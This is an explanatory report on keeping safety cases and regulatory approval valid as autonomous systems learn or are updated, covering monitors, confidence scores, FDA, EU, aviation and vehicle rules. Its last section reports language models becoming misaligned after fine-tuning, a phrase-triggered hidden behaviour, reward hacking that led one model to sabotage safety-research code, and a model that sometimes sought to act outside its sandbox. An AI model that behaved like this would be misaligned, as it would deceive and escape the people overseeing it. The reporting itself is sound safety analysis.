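| Runtime certification | The claims, the assumptions, the argument and the possible responses | Checks the assumptions and claims, records anomalies and selects a response |
| Dynamic safety case | The argument, the main sources of uncertainty and the data that bear on each claim | Analyses the data and updates confidence in the claims |
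| ENTRUST | The requirements, incomplete models of the system, the available configurations, the safe state and the outline of the argument | Completes the models with measurements, checks the configurations, changes the settings and completes the argument |

ENTRUST automates the most because people have settled so much beforehand. Its arguments assume that the requirements are correct and that the vehicle works as designed. Every configuration is defined before the vehicle enters the water, and the controller looks for the best one. If the vehicle learned to pick up objects from the seabed, the controller would have no model for working out whether that was safe.

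### One change from trigger to decision

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole update could run, from the first sign of change to the repaired safety case. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. If the radiation passes a first threshold, the robot slows down, and if the radiation passes a second, the robot stops and waits for retrieval. The robot also ends its mission if its battery runs low.

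Suppose the safety case assumes that each of the patrol's four legs uses at most 10% of the battery's capacity, and requires the robot to abandon the patrol if its charge falls below 20%. A robot that sets out with 65% should finish with at least 25%. As the battery ages, each leg comes to use 12%, so the robot would finish with 17%, which is below the limit.

The update begins when a monitor detects that the assumption about the robot's battery use is false and reopens the claim that depends on it. Each claim in the safety case is linked to the models and results that support it, so software can then list the other claims that depend on battery use. The list includes "the robot completes its patrol" but not "the robot slows down when radiation passes the first threshold". The software sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.

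The next step is to gather new evidence. When engineers write the safety case, they record with each claim an estimate of the effort needed to support it again. Software can rerun the checks that take little effort, such as using a model with random events to calculate the probability that the battery runs low. Engineers handle claims that are complex or have serious consequences. Each claim can also have a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and stays open until the new evidence reaches that level.

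Finally, somebody has to decide what to do. Software could make the robot wait until it is at least 68% charged, which would restore the margin in the calculation. But an old battery may also fail suddenly, and an engineer has to judge whether the calculation still describes it. Going back to the previous software would help if a recent update had caused the extra consumption, but not if the cause was an ageing battery.

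Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only part of this sequence. Whenever someone saves a changed list of properties, their program recalculates the probabilities and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still add the links and cost estimates by hand. They also manually link the results of a second tool, which proves, for example, that the controller cannot get stuck. That proof covered a model with 209 states. Abeywickrama and colleagues have yet to add the monitors, the confidence scores and the tracing of changes, or to apply the method to robots that learn.

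The radiation robot also shows that a renewed proof does not check whether the requirement itself is right. Abeywickrama and colleagues at one point describe the robot's emergency mode as immediate withdrawal, but the controller they verified halts the robot where it is, in a spot where radiation has just passed the higher threshold. After every update, software can prove again that the robot always halts, but this does not establish whether it would do better to back away, given that someone may have to go in and fetch it.

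### Tracing what a change affects

Everything after the trigger depends on the tracing. If the software misses an affected claim, the safety case will contain old evidence that looks current. If it marks too many, people have to redo work unnecessarily. A survey cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues found that existing methods tend to be overly pessimistic, and that maintaining a safety case is still largely manual, expensive and prone to error. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, 2015) uses a real industrial system to address this problem, and extends an existing maintenance process to identify the possible consequences of a change.

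Another approach is to divide the safety case into connected modules, so that a change in one does not always require rechecking the others. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines this modular structure with dynamic safety cases, for systems that reconfigure themselves during use.

Dividing a safety case into modules is only useful if the parts of the system are equally separate. Rushby's 2007 paper gives the example of two programs, a sender and a receiver, that share a processor. Engineers may have verified the sender on its own, with assumptions about which messages the receiver might lose or repeat. But if nothing isolates the two programs, a faulty receiver can overwrite the sender's memory or take all the processor's time. Rushby notes that the usual assumptions don't cover these failures.

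A learned component can do the same kind of damage without being faulty. Suppose the warehouse robot learns better routes, but the new route planner uses so much of the processor that the brakes react after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2. At 3.6 m/s, the robot travels an extra 1.1 metres before it starts to brake. The brakes themselves haven't changed, and the safety case may not link them to the route planner. Engineers can prevent this by reserving memory and processor time for the braking software, so that the safety case is right to leave out the link.

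### Recalculating confidence

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show in detail how software might update the confidence in a claim. Their example is a car's detector for the traffic cones around roadworks. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, these are

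belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In tests before use, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of about 96%. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty, because 0.001 does not account for doubts about the quality of the test images.

During a drive, a monitor checks video frames ten at a time. It records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones, and a success for each of the others. Adding these counts to the 2,440 earlier observations would have little effect. Even ten violations would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.952.

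Herd and Heinemann therefore penalise violations. Their rule first adds the new evidence, then moves some of the belief in the claim into disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Ten violations in ten frames give a disbelief of 10/12, or about 0.83, for that window. If the rule moved the same fraction of the belief in the claim, about 0.16 would remain. Without violations, the belief rises slowly.

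This deliberately departs from ordinary probability, and it makes the score more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of whether the claim is true. In simulated drives, the score dropped when the detector missed cones and then slowly recovered, as Herd and Heinemann wanted. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence.

The details of the monitor matter more than the formula. Suppose every frame contains five cones and the detector always misses two. It finds only 60% of the cones, far below the 96% in the safety case, but the monitor records no violations because the detector never misses half the cones in a frame. Confidence in the detector therefore rises. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would increase confidence that the car can detect roadworks. Engineers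 could fix both problems by counting individual cones and ignoring empty frames. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and that their rule assumes successive windows are independent.

On a real road, there is also no simulator to give the monitor the true number of cones. A car can get some of this information indirectly. For example, if a detected pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next, the detector has probably made a mistake. But this check won't reveal a cone that the detector never found.

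A long run without violations may also mean that the monitor is broken. Rushby's 2007 paper mentions an analysis in which, under some starting beliefs, more tests without a failure reduced confidence in whatever was judging the tests, instead of increasing confidence in the system. Engineers can check the monitor by sometimes feeding it a recording of a known failure and seeing whether it reacts.

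Software can use the score to decide when to call someone. Herd and Heinemann suggest calling someone when disbelief passes a threshold, and waiting until a drop has lasted for some time so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth. Waiting seems reasonable for a missed cone at the roadside but not for a missed pedestrian. The slow recovery is also a concern, because the score can return to normal before anyone has found out what went wrong. For serious violations, it would be safer to keep the claim open until a person closes it, whatever the score.

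### Making the work proportionate to the change

Engineers who change just 1% of a detector's training data may currently have to redo its whole safety case. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, want the effort to match the size of the change. They start from AMLAS, a method they helped to develop, which leads engineers through six stages, from defining the scope of the safety work to installing the trained model. Under current practice, engineers repeat all six stages after retraining.

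In transfer assurance, engineers first go through the safety case and create monitors for the assumptions that could fail. If a speech recogniser learned from adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. Sometimes the monitor has to track the surroundings more than the model. Suppose an object recogniser is right 87% of the time and encounters a certain object once every 10 hours, so it makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If the object becomes five times as common, it makes one about every 15 hours, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

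When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess the impact. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate this step, because the assessor has to understand the safety case and why the monitor is there. The assessor might keep the system away from the new conditions, which requires no retraining. Otherwise, engineers retrain part of the model. They can freeze some layers of a neural network and train only the rest, an established technique called transfer learning. Picardi and colleagues hope to reuse the evidence about the frozen layers and the old data, just as transfer learning reuses the layers themselves.

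The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Suppose the frozen layers of a stop-sign detector measure two features of an image, a and b, and the last layer reports a sign when 2a + b is at least 2. The detector misses signs covered in snow, so its developers add some snowy images to the training data and retrain the last layer, which now reports a sign when a + 2b is at least 2.

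| Sign | a | b | Old score, 2a + b | New score, a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0, found | 3.0, found |
| Covered in snow | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8, missed | 2.1, found |
| Half hidden by a branch | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2, found | 1.4, missed |

The frozen layers compute exactly what they did before, so all the evidence about them is still correct. The update was meant to affect only the detection of snowy signs, but the detector has stopped finding signs behind branches. Engineers who tested only ordinary and snowy signs would conclude that the update was an improvement.

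Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for assuring part of such a model. Until someone does, it makes sense to reduce people's work rather than the number of tests. The labels on the old images are still correct, so software can easily run the new model on all of them. This would catch the branch problem if some of those images showed half-hidden signs. People can then spend their time on the new images and on the cases where the old and new models disagree.

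### Detecting that the certificate no longer applies

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose a more modest kind of automation, which they call self-certification. The system checks whether it is still within the bounds under which people certified it. It should detect that it is leaving those bounds, or about to, and keep the problem from getting worse, but they don't expect it to certify itself again.

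The design includes a "self model", which describes the system's parts and what each should be doing. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, it has probably developed a fault. A separate "safety model" contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case. A decision-making program compares the two models and chooses what to do.

In Fisher and colleagues' example, a drone has to send its flight status to its operator at least once a second, and its antenna is damaged. According to the self model, the antenna works only if it can both send and receive, so the monitor reports that the drone may no longer meet the requirement. The decision program then checks whether the antenna can still send. If so, the drone can continue. Otherwise, the program looks for another way to communicate, and in the worst case the drone makes an emergency landing.

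The self model would show that the warehouse robot brakes less well when towing, and the robot could slow down or stop and call an engineer. Like any other monitor, the self model would not detect the swinging cart unless the engineers had thought to check for it. Fisher and colleagues expect to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents and extracting the limits from them automatically would be very hard.

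A machine that stops learning and alerts a person when it leaves its specified limits is much easier to justify than one that approves wider limits for itself. The engineers have to show that it detects when it has left those limits and that it can then reach a safe state. A warehouse robot can do this by stopping where it is, but a drone needs a safe place to land.

### Releasing updates at a pace people can follow

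Developers usually keep people in charge by making offline updates, which are released only after someone has investigated any test failures and approved the new version. The developers can then install it on a few machines before the rest.

But waiting also has a cost, because an update may make the machine safer. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 20 hours a day and together injure someone once in a million hours. During a four-week review they work 560,000 hours, so the expected number of injuries is 0.56. An update would probably halve that to 0.28, but there is a 5% chance that it is ten times as dangerous as the current version. If the company installed it without a review and discovered any problem only after four weeks, the expected number of injuries would be

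0.95 × 0.28 + 0.05 × 5.6 ≈ 0.55

The two choices are almost equally dangerous. If the chance of a bad update is above about 5%, the company should wait for the review, assuming the review would catch the problem. For a small repair to a known fault, the chance may be well below 5%, and a long review could do more harm than good. This is the strongest reason to automate as much of the evidence as possible, because automation shortens the wait and still leaves the decision to people.

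Installing the update on a few machines limits the harm but may reveal very little. Ten robots work 5,600 hours in four weeks. Even if the new version injures someone once every 100,000 hours, ten times the old rate, the chance that anyone gets hurt during the trial is only about 5%. The company would have to look for more common warning signs, such as emergency stops.

In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The company began installing corrected software nine days later, finished in January and recalled the earlier version in February 2024. A human-paced release process can still release unsafe software, and because the cars shared that software, each had the same weakness until it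 was updated. However, the process did give Waymo a specific version to correct and another to replace it with. If each car had been learning separately, engineers would first have had to find out which cars had the problem.

Review also takes a lot of labour. Suppose the 1,000 robots learn continually, and software selects 40 changes a week that need a person's judgement. If a careful review takes three hours, the reviews take 120 hours a week, which is the work of at least three engineers. A single engineer would have only an hour for each change. A tracing method that marks too many claims as affected adds more reviews without improving safety.

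Under this pressure, review can easily become a formality. Suppose 1 in 200 of the selected changes is dangerous. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time and approves a dangerous change about once every five weeks. That change may not injure anyone for months, and until it does, this reviewer's record looks better than that of a careful colleague who sometimes rejects a safe change.

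More evidence doesn't necessarily help reviewers. Rushby's 2007 paper cites an analysis of aircraft software at the two most demanding levels of the DO-178B standard. Level A requires more testing than Level B, but the analysis found significant numbers of anomalies in both, with no discernible difference in their rates. Rushby suggests that some suppliers may develop software for both levels in the same way and just do the extra tests for Level A. He takes the result partly as a reason to combine different kinds of evidence, because the analysis found anomalies in code that had already passed its tests.

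A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting changes it knows to be dangerous. If it hides 20 among the real ones and the reviewers reject 12, they are catching about 60% of changes of that kind. If they reject only two, the company should either slow the learning or hire more reviewers. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted changes and withdraw any approved ones before they reach a working robot.

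## What do regulators and standards allow after approval?

A company that has finished its own review of an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it. Most regulators consider whether the updated system still does the task they approved and whether the company described the change before the approval.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes when it approves the device.

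In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers of all kinds of devices the option of using a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, is the final guidance for devices that use AI. It makes recommendations, and manufacturers don't have to have a plan. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) is a draft that covers devices more generally.

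A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, including the results each change must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance, the FDA illustrated this with a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers as a doctor uses it. The system comes with a drug that makes the images clearer. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Retraining makes the software 20% faster, and tests show that its performance is statistically equivalent to the original's. The manufacturer records the change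 and releases it without asking the FDA again. The manufacturer then wants a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't include dose changes, so this version needs a new submission.

Much depends on what "statistically equivalent" means. Suppose the old version finds 94% of cancers and the new one only 90%, and the manufacturer tests each on a separate set of 200 cancers. An ordinary test for a difference at the 5% level would detect the drop only about a third of the time. If the manufacturer took "no significant difference" to mean "equivalent", it would usually release the worse version. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any drop is smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, each set would need about 760 cancers, even if both versions scored 94%.

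The FDA expects the protocol to set out in advance how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, carry out the statistical analysis and install updates. It should also explain how the manufacturer will keep its test data separate, which reduces the risk that a model passes because its developers tuned it to the test.

The impact assessment should compare the device after each change with the device before any changes. It should also discuss how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. This could catch dangers that arise only from a combination of changes, such as the warehouse robot tipping over when it both corners faster and carries a higher stack. The FDA applies a similar rule when a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must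 compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, a series of small declines could lower the standard for every later device.

### Automatic changes and changes of use

The FDA's plans can cover changes that software makes without human involvement. The National Law Review describes the guidance as applying both to these automatic changes, or "continuous learning", and to changes that need human input or review. The manufacturer must state which kind it intends. The plan must still describe any automatic change, and the manufacturer must be able to test it, so the FDA has not given devices general permission to learn.

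The plan must also state whether every device will receive the same change. According to Healthcare Dive, a manufacturer may propose changes that vary with the characteristics of a clinical site. A version made for one hospital might suit its scanner and patients better, but few hospitals could supply enough evidence to check it. A hospital that saw 60 relevant cancers a year would take more than 12 years to collect the 760 cancers used in the equivalence example.

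The scheme does not cover changes to a device's intended use. An update that let the imaging system diagnose a different disease would probably be such a change. The FDA lists three kinds of change that may be suitable. The manufacturer can retrain the software to perform better on the same type of input. It can let the software accept new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner. It can also add a claim about a particular group of patients, if those patients belong to the population for which the FDA originally authorised the device.

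The legislation also requires the device to remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore cannot win approval for an inadequate device by promising that it will learn. Changing the plan later generally requires a new submission. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

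This is a working version of the certificate that covers a range of systems instead of just one. The range is narrow, and people define it before learning starts.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that mark exams or select job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many high-risk uses the provider does this itself, so an "approved" system may have been assessed only by the company that sells it.

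A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change counts as substantial if it happens after the system goes on sale, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must describe in detail the change and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, describe this learning as adapting how a system carries out its functions. That is very close to the distinction between improving at a known function and acquiring a new one.

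Suppose a provider sells software that marks essays. The provider states in the documentation that the software will adjust to teachers' corrections each term, and that a new version must agree with a panel of examiners on at least 90% of essays. An update within those terms needs no new assessment. If the software also starts to predict which students will drop out, its purpose has changed and the provider must assess it again. Changes between these two are harder to classify. For example, if the software began to comment on students' reasoning as well as mark their essays, the provider would have to decide whether "marking essays" includes that.

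These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

### Aviation

EASA's machine learning guidance excludes learning in operation (online learning). The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them, and assumes the model is frozen when EASA approves it. EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into formal rules.

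A developer can still retrain the model on the ground and apply to have the new version approved as a change to the aircraft's design. EU aviation law classifies such changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's airworthiness, including its reliability and operating characteristics, and an approved design organisation may be allowed to approve it without going to EASA. Major changes need closer examination. The classification depends on the effect of the change, so an improvement to an existing function can be major. That seems sensible, given what happened to the X-15 when an adaptive system changed only its gains.

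### Road vehicles

The main international rule on software updates for cars is UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021. It requires the manufacturer to show that it has a sound process for managing updates, and the vehicle to be able to receive them safely. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects any approved system. It must also record whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off when the vehicle was approved. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority. Otherwise it can release the update itself, so this regulation allows some new functions without fresh approval. A car could receive a new parking display this way, but the manufacturer would have to go back to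 the authority to change the car's approved steering system.

Each approval can have a software identification number, which changes when an update requires a new or extended approval. This works well if thousands of cars run the same version, but if every car learned separately, two cars with the same number could drive differently. The regulation's record-keeping therefore fits offline updates much better than online learning.

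UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The approved function works only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. If a car got better at keeping its distance on such a road, its approval would still not cover driving itself through a town.

Authorisations under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also identify a vehicle's self-driving features and the places and circumstances in which people may use them. The government can later vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act is coming into force in stages and leaves much of the detail to regulations.

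Following a standard, unlike following these rules, does not give a company permission to sell anything. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case that the developer keeps up to date as the product and its surroundings change. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles during development and after release. A developer could use either standard to justify a new function, but would have to find the new hazards and add them to the safety case.

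### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

The most detailed advice on changing a system comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers and researchers. SCSC (2022) is the third edition of its guidance on autonomous systems in any industry. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same stated aim, but the web page of the Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group still presents the third edition.

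The first edition of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) had three objectives for adaptation: inappropriate or unauthorised changes should not occur; the system should behave appropriately before, during and after a change; and the copies in a fleet should be suitably similar. The 2022 edition keeps the first two and moves its advice on fleets to an objective about interactions between systems. These objectives matter most for online learning and for updates that developers release after reduced testing. They are much less relevant if every new version goes through the full engineering process.

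An inappropriate change is one that fails to achieve its aims, for example by making performance worse in common or rare situations. To prevent such changes, the SCSC suggests a fixed set of test situations, each with a minimum level of performance. Developers would reject an update that fell below the minimum in any situation, however well it did on average. This would have caught the stop-sign detector that learned to find snowy signs but stopped finding half-hidden ones, as long as half-hidden signs had their own minimum.

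The SCSC compares this with the standard tests for flight simulators, but warns that aviation is unusually well understood. In other fields, test situations are harder to choose, and the set may have to change when the system or its surroundings change.

Rare situations are even harder to deal with, because an update that helps in ordinary traffic may make the car perform worse in a tunnel fire, which the tests may cover poorly or not at all. The SCSC accepts that developers will often have to balance performance in ordinary situations against performance in rare ones, and wants them to justify that balance with evidence. The balance is easier to justify if a separate safety mechanism prevents the worst failures.

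An unauthorised change is one that nobody with the proper authority has approved, such as a change made by an attacker, a rogue employee, or a developer who skips part of the release process. The SCSC does not count online learning as an unauthorised change, because the engineers approved the learning mechanism at the start. On this view, the certificate covers the system and any behaviour it may learn. Winfield's view is the opposite, that learning voids the certificate. The SCSC's position is reasonable only if the original evidence covers the behaviours the system could learn.

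An outsider can also change a learning system without touching its software, by controlling what it experiences. The SCSC covers this under protection from hostile people. As a partial defence, Alexander and colleagues suggest letting the system learn only from inputs similar to those it has already seen. The range of acceptable inputs can then grow gradually. A patient attacker could presumably exploit this by making each input slightly less familiar than the last.

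### Making the change safely

Even a good update can cause an accident if it arrives at the wrong moment. One option the SCSC describes is to run two copies of the learned component, though this is possible only in some systems. One copy adapts while the other controls the machine, and software switches between them at a suitable time. The second copy also provides a spare if hardware fails.

A machine that holds only one copy of its software usually has to stop work while an update is installed. A car might install updates only when it is stationary and empty, with the engine off and the parking brake on, or only at its owner's garage or a dealer's workshop. The developer then has to make sure the car doesn't go for months without meeting these conditions, and that nobody drives it away before the installation has finished.

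If an installation fails, built-in checks should detect it and restore the last version known to work. But this also restores any serious fault the update was meant to fix. The SCSC therefore wants every system to have a safe state it can stay in for a considerable time. Stopping may not be enough for a car, because it could stop on a level crossing.

Drivers and operators also have to keep up with the changes, since they may have learned how the machine behaved 20 updates ago. Each update may be too small to justify a training course, but together they may make the machine unfamiliar. The SCSC suggests retraining people at fixed intervals and limiting how much the machine can change in between. Developers could instead measure the accumulated change and require training when it passes a threshold. The SCSC warns that, either way, the company has a financial reason to set the limit too high.

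### Variety across a fleet

If every machine runs the same software, one hidden fault can affect all of them at once. Keeping several versions in use reduces this risk, and the SCSC points out that operators of large data centres already avoid running the same version at every site. But older versions may have known faults. Suppose an update halves a robot's injury rate, and the company leaves 20% of its fleet on the old version. The fleet's expected injuries are then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of the original number, compared with 0.5 if every robot had the update. Keeping the old version on some robots therefore raises expected injuries by 20%, in return for protection against a hidden fault that may not exist.

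Online learning makes copies of the same system behave differently, even when nobody intends it. Two cars of the same model may respond differently to a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, and people who have learned to predict one may misjudge the other. The SCSC suggests collecting information from all or some of the machines, reproducing their behaviour in simulation, and running each version through the same standard scenarios. Developers can also give the versions a wide sample of inputs and count how often their answers differ, though neither method determines how much difference is acceptable.

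By 2022 engineers had applied the objectives in the SCSC's guidance in several projects, but the SCSC still considered their theoretical justification much stronger than their practical one and did not regard them as "proven through use".

### Which rules allow new functions?

| Rule or guidance | Status | Improving an approved function | Adding a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Optional, final guidance | No new submission if the plan covers the change | New submission if the intended use changes |
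| EU AI Act | Law, high-risk duties postponed | No new assessment if the provider determined the change in advance | New assessment if the purpose changes |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Offline, as a new frozen version | Offline, as a change to the design |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it | New or extended approval if the change affects an existing one | The same, and the manufacturer must record the new function |
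| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary standards | Developer updates the safety evidence | Developer also analyses the new hazards |
| SCSC objectives | Voluntary guidance | Must meet the minimum in every test situation | Allowed in principle, but needs its own safety argument |

None of these rules bans new functions, but they ban or give no support to a system that starts using a new function just because it has learned it. The FDA and the EU come closest to approving continued learning, by having people describe the permitted changes first. The UN regulation allows some new functions without fresh approval, but only after the manufacturer has concluded that they don't affect what the authorities approved.

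### Is advance approval too narrow?

A critic could object that a manufacturer can list only the improvements it has already thought of, while the attraction of machine learning is that it may find others. The FDA narrows the list further by recommending a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Improvements outside the plan still have to wait for approval, which can harm patients. Suppose a retrained device would find an extra 2% of the 10,000 cancers it examines each year. If approval takes six months, doctors will miss about 100 cancers that the new version would have found.

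A new use can endanger patients even if the software is as accurate as before. Suppose a device detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. When doctors use it on patients with symptoms, 20% of whom have cancer, about 83% of its alarms are correct. If a clinic then uses it to screen the general population, in which 0.5% have cancer, only about 9% of its alarms are correct, so most of the people sent for a biopsy are healthy. The model has not changed, and testing its sensitivity and specificity would not reveal the problem. Someone also has to check who the new patients are and how a false alarm would affect them.

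This is a good reason to examine new uses separately, but not to examine them slowly. The FDA has some ways of reducing the work. A manufacturer can discuss a proposed plan with the agency before submitting it. When amending the plan later, it can mark the differences from the approved version, and it may be able to use a simplified application if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. Such methods are most likely to exist for familiar improvements, so the surprising discoveries the critic has in mind will probably still take the longest to review.

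## How far does this work for general-purpose AI models that gain new abilities?

A predetermined change control plan starts with a list of the changes a manufacturer intends to make. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would struggle to write such a plan because they don't have a complete list of what their models can already do. They train these large neural networks first to predict the next piece of text, then to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. Lee and colleagues, in their work on safety cases for AI, point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it.

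The model's behaviour also depends on what people connect it to. Suppose the warehouse's owner uses a language model to answer staff questions about shifts, then connects it to the system that books forklift trucks. The model can now send a truck into an aisle where people are working, so it has a new function and a new hazard without being retrained. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks, operates among whatever files, websites and users it encounters, so a description of its operating conditions might have to cover much of the internet.

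The owner may not know that a recheck is due. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the warehouse's safety case would describe a model that is no longer in use.

Developers usually freeze these models before release and change them through offline updates, so there is some time to check each version. The greater difficulty is that one update can affect thousands of tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work toward a goal over a long period through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. This persistence is useful in almost any long task, but it also made the model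 harder to contain.

### Side effects of a narrow change

Tracing the effects of an update works only if engineers can tell which behaviours it affects. They often can't after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) gave early evidence, from two models that are now obsolete, that harmless training data could undo part of a model's safety training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests from 5.5% to 31.8%. For a small version of Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

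Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger side effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

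In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had requested it for a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The code alone was therefore not the cause, and a reviewer who read only the code could not have told which set of examples was dangerous. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they contained that phrase, so tests without it would have missed the problem.

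Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Models trained on this advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The version of Betley and colleagues' work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported a highest rate of about 50%. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked the effect to a pattern of activity inside the network and found that a few hundred good examples could restore the model's behaviour.

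Developers are unlikely to train on deliberately bad advice, but they can produce similar effects by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task, called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. As it did, it also became misaligned in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had given the model documents describing the cheats, so the experiment shows that this can happen in realistic training but not how often it does.

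Engineers who retrained the stop-sign detector could catch side effects by running the new version on all the old images. Developers of a language model can rerun all their old tests too, and these experiments are a strong reason to do so even after a small update. But a side effect can appear in a kind of task that none of those tests covers.

### When developers recheck

If developers can't predict which updates will be dangerous, they need a rule for when to recheck. Current rules base this on the amount of training, the model's capabilities, or the time since the last evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

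OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, based the timing of evaluations partly on the amount of training. As quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to run evaluations at every doubling of "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better training methods. A tenfold increase would lead to three evaluations, at two, four and eight times the original amount.

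Computation is easy to measure, but this rule is nearly useless for fine-tuning. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples contains 500 tokens (words or parts of words), fine-tuning uses 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that increases the total by about 0.00003%, far short of doubling it.

Laws also use training computation, mainly to decide which models to regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the definitions in these laws to decide which models it covers.

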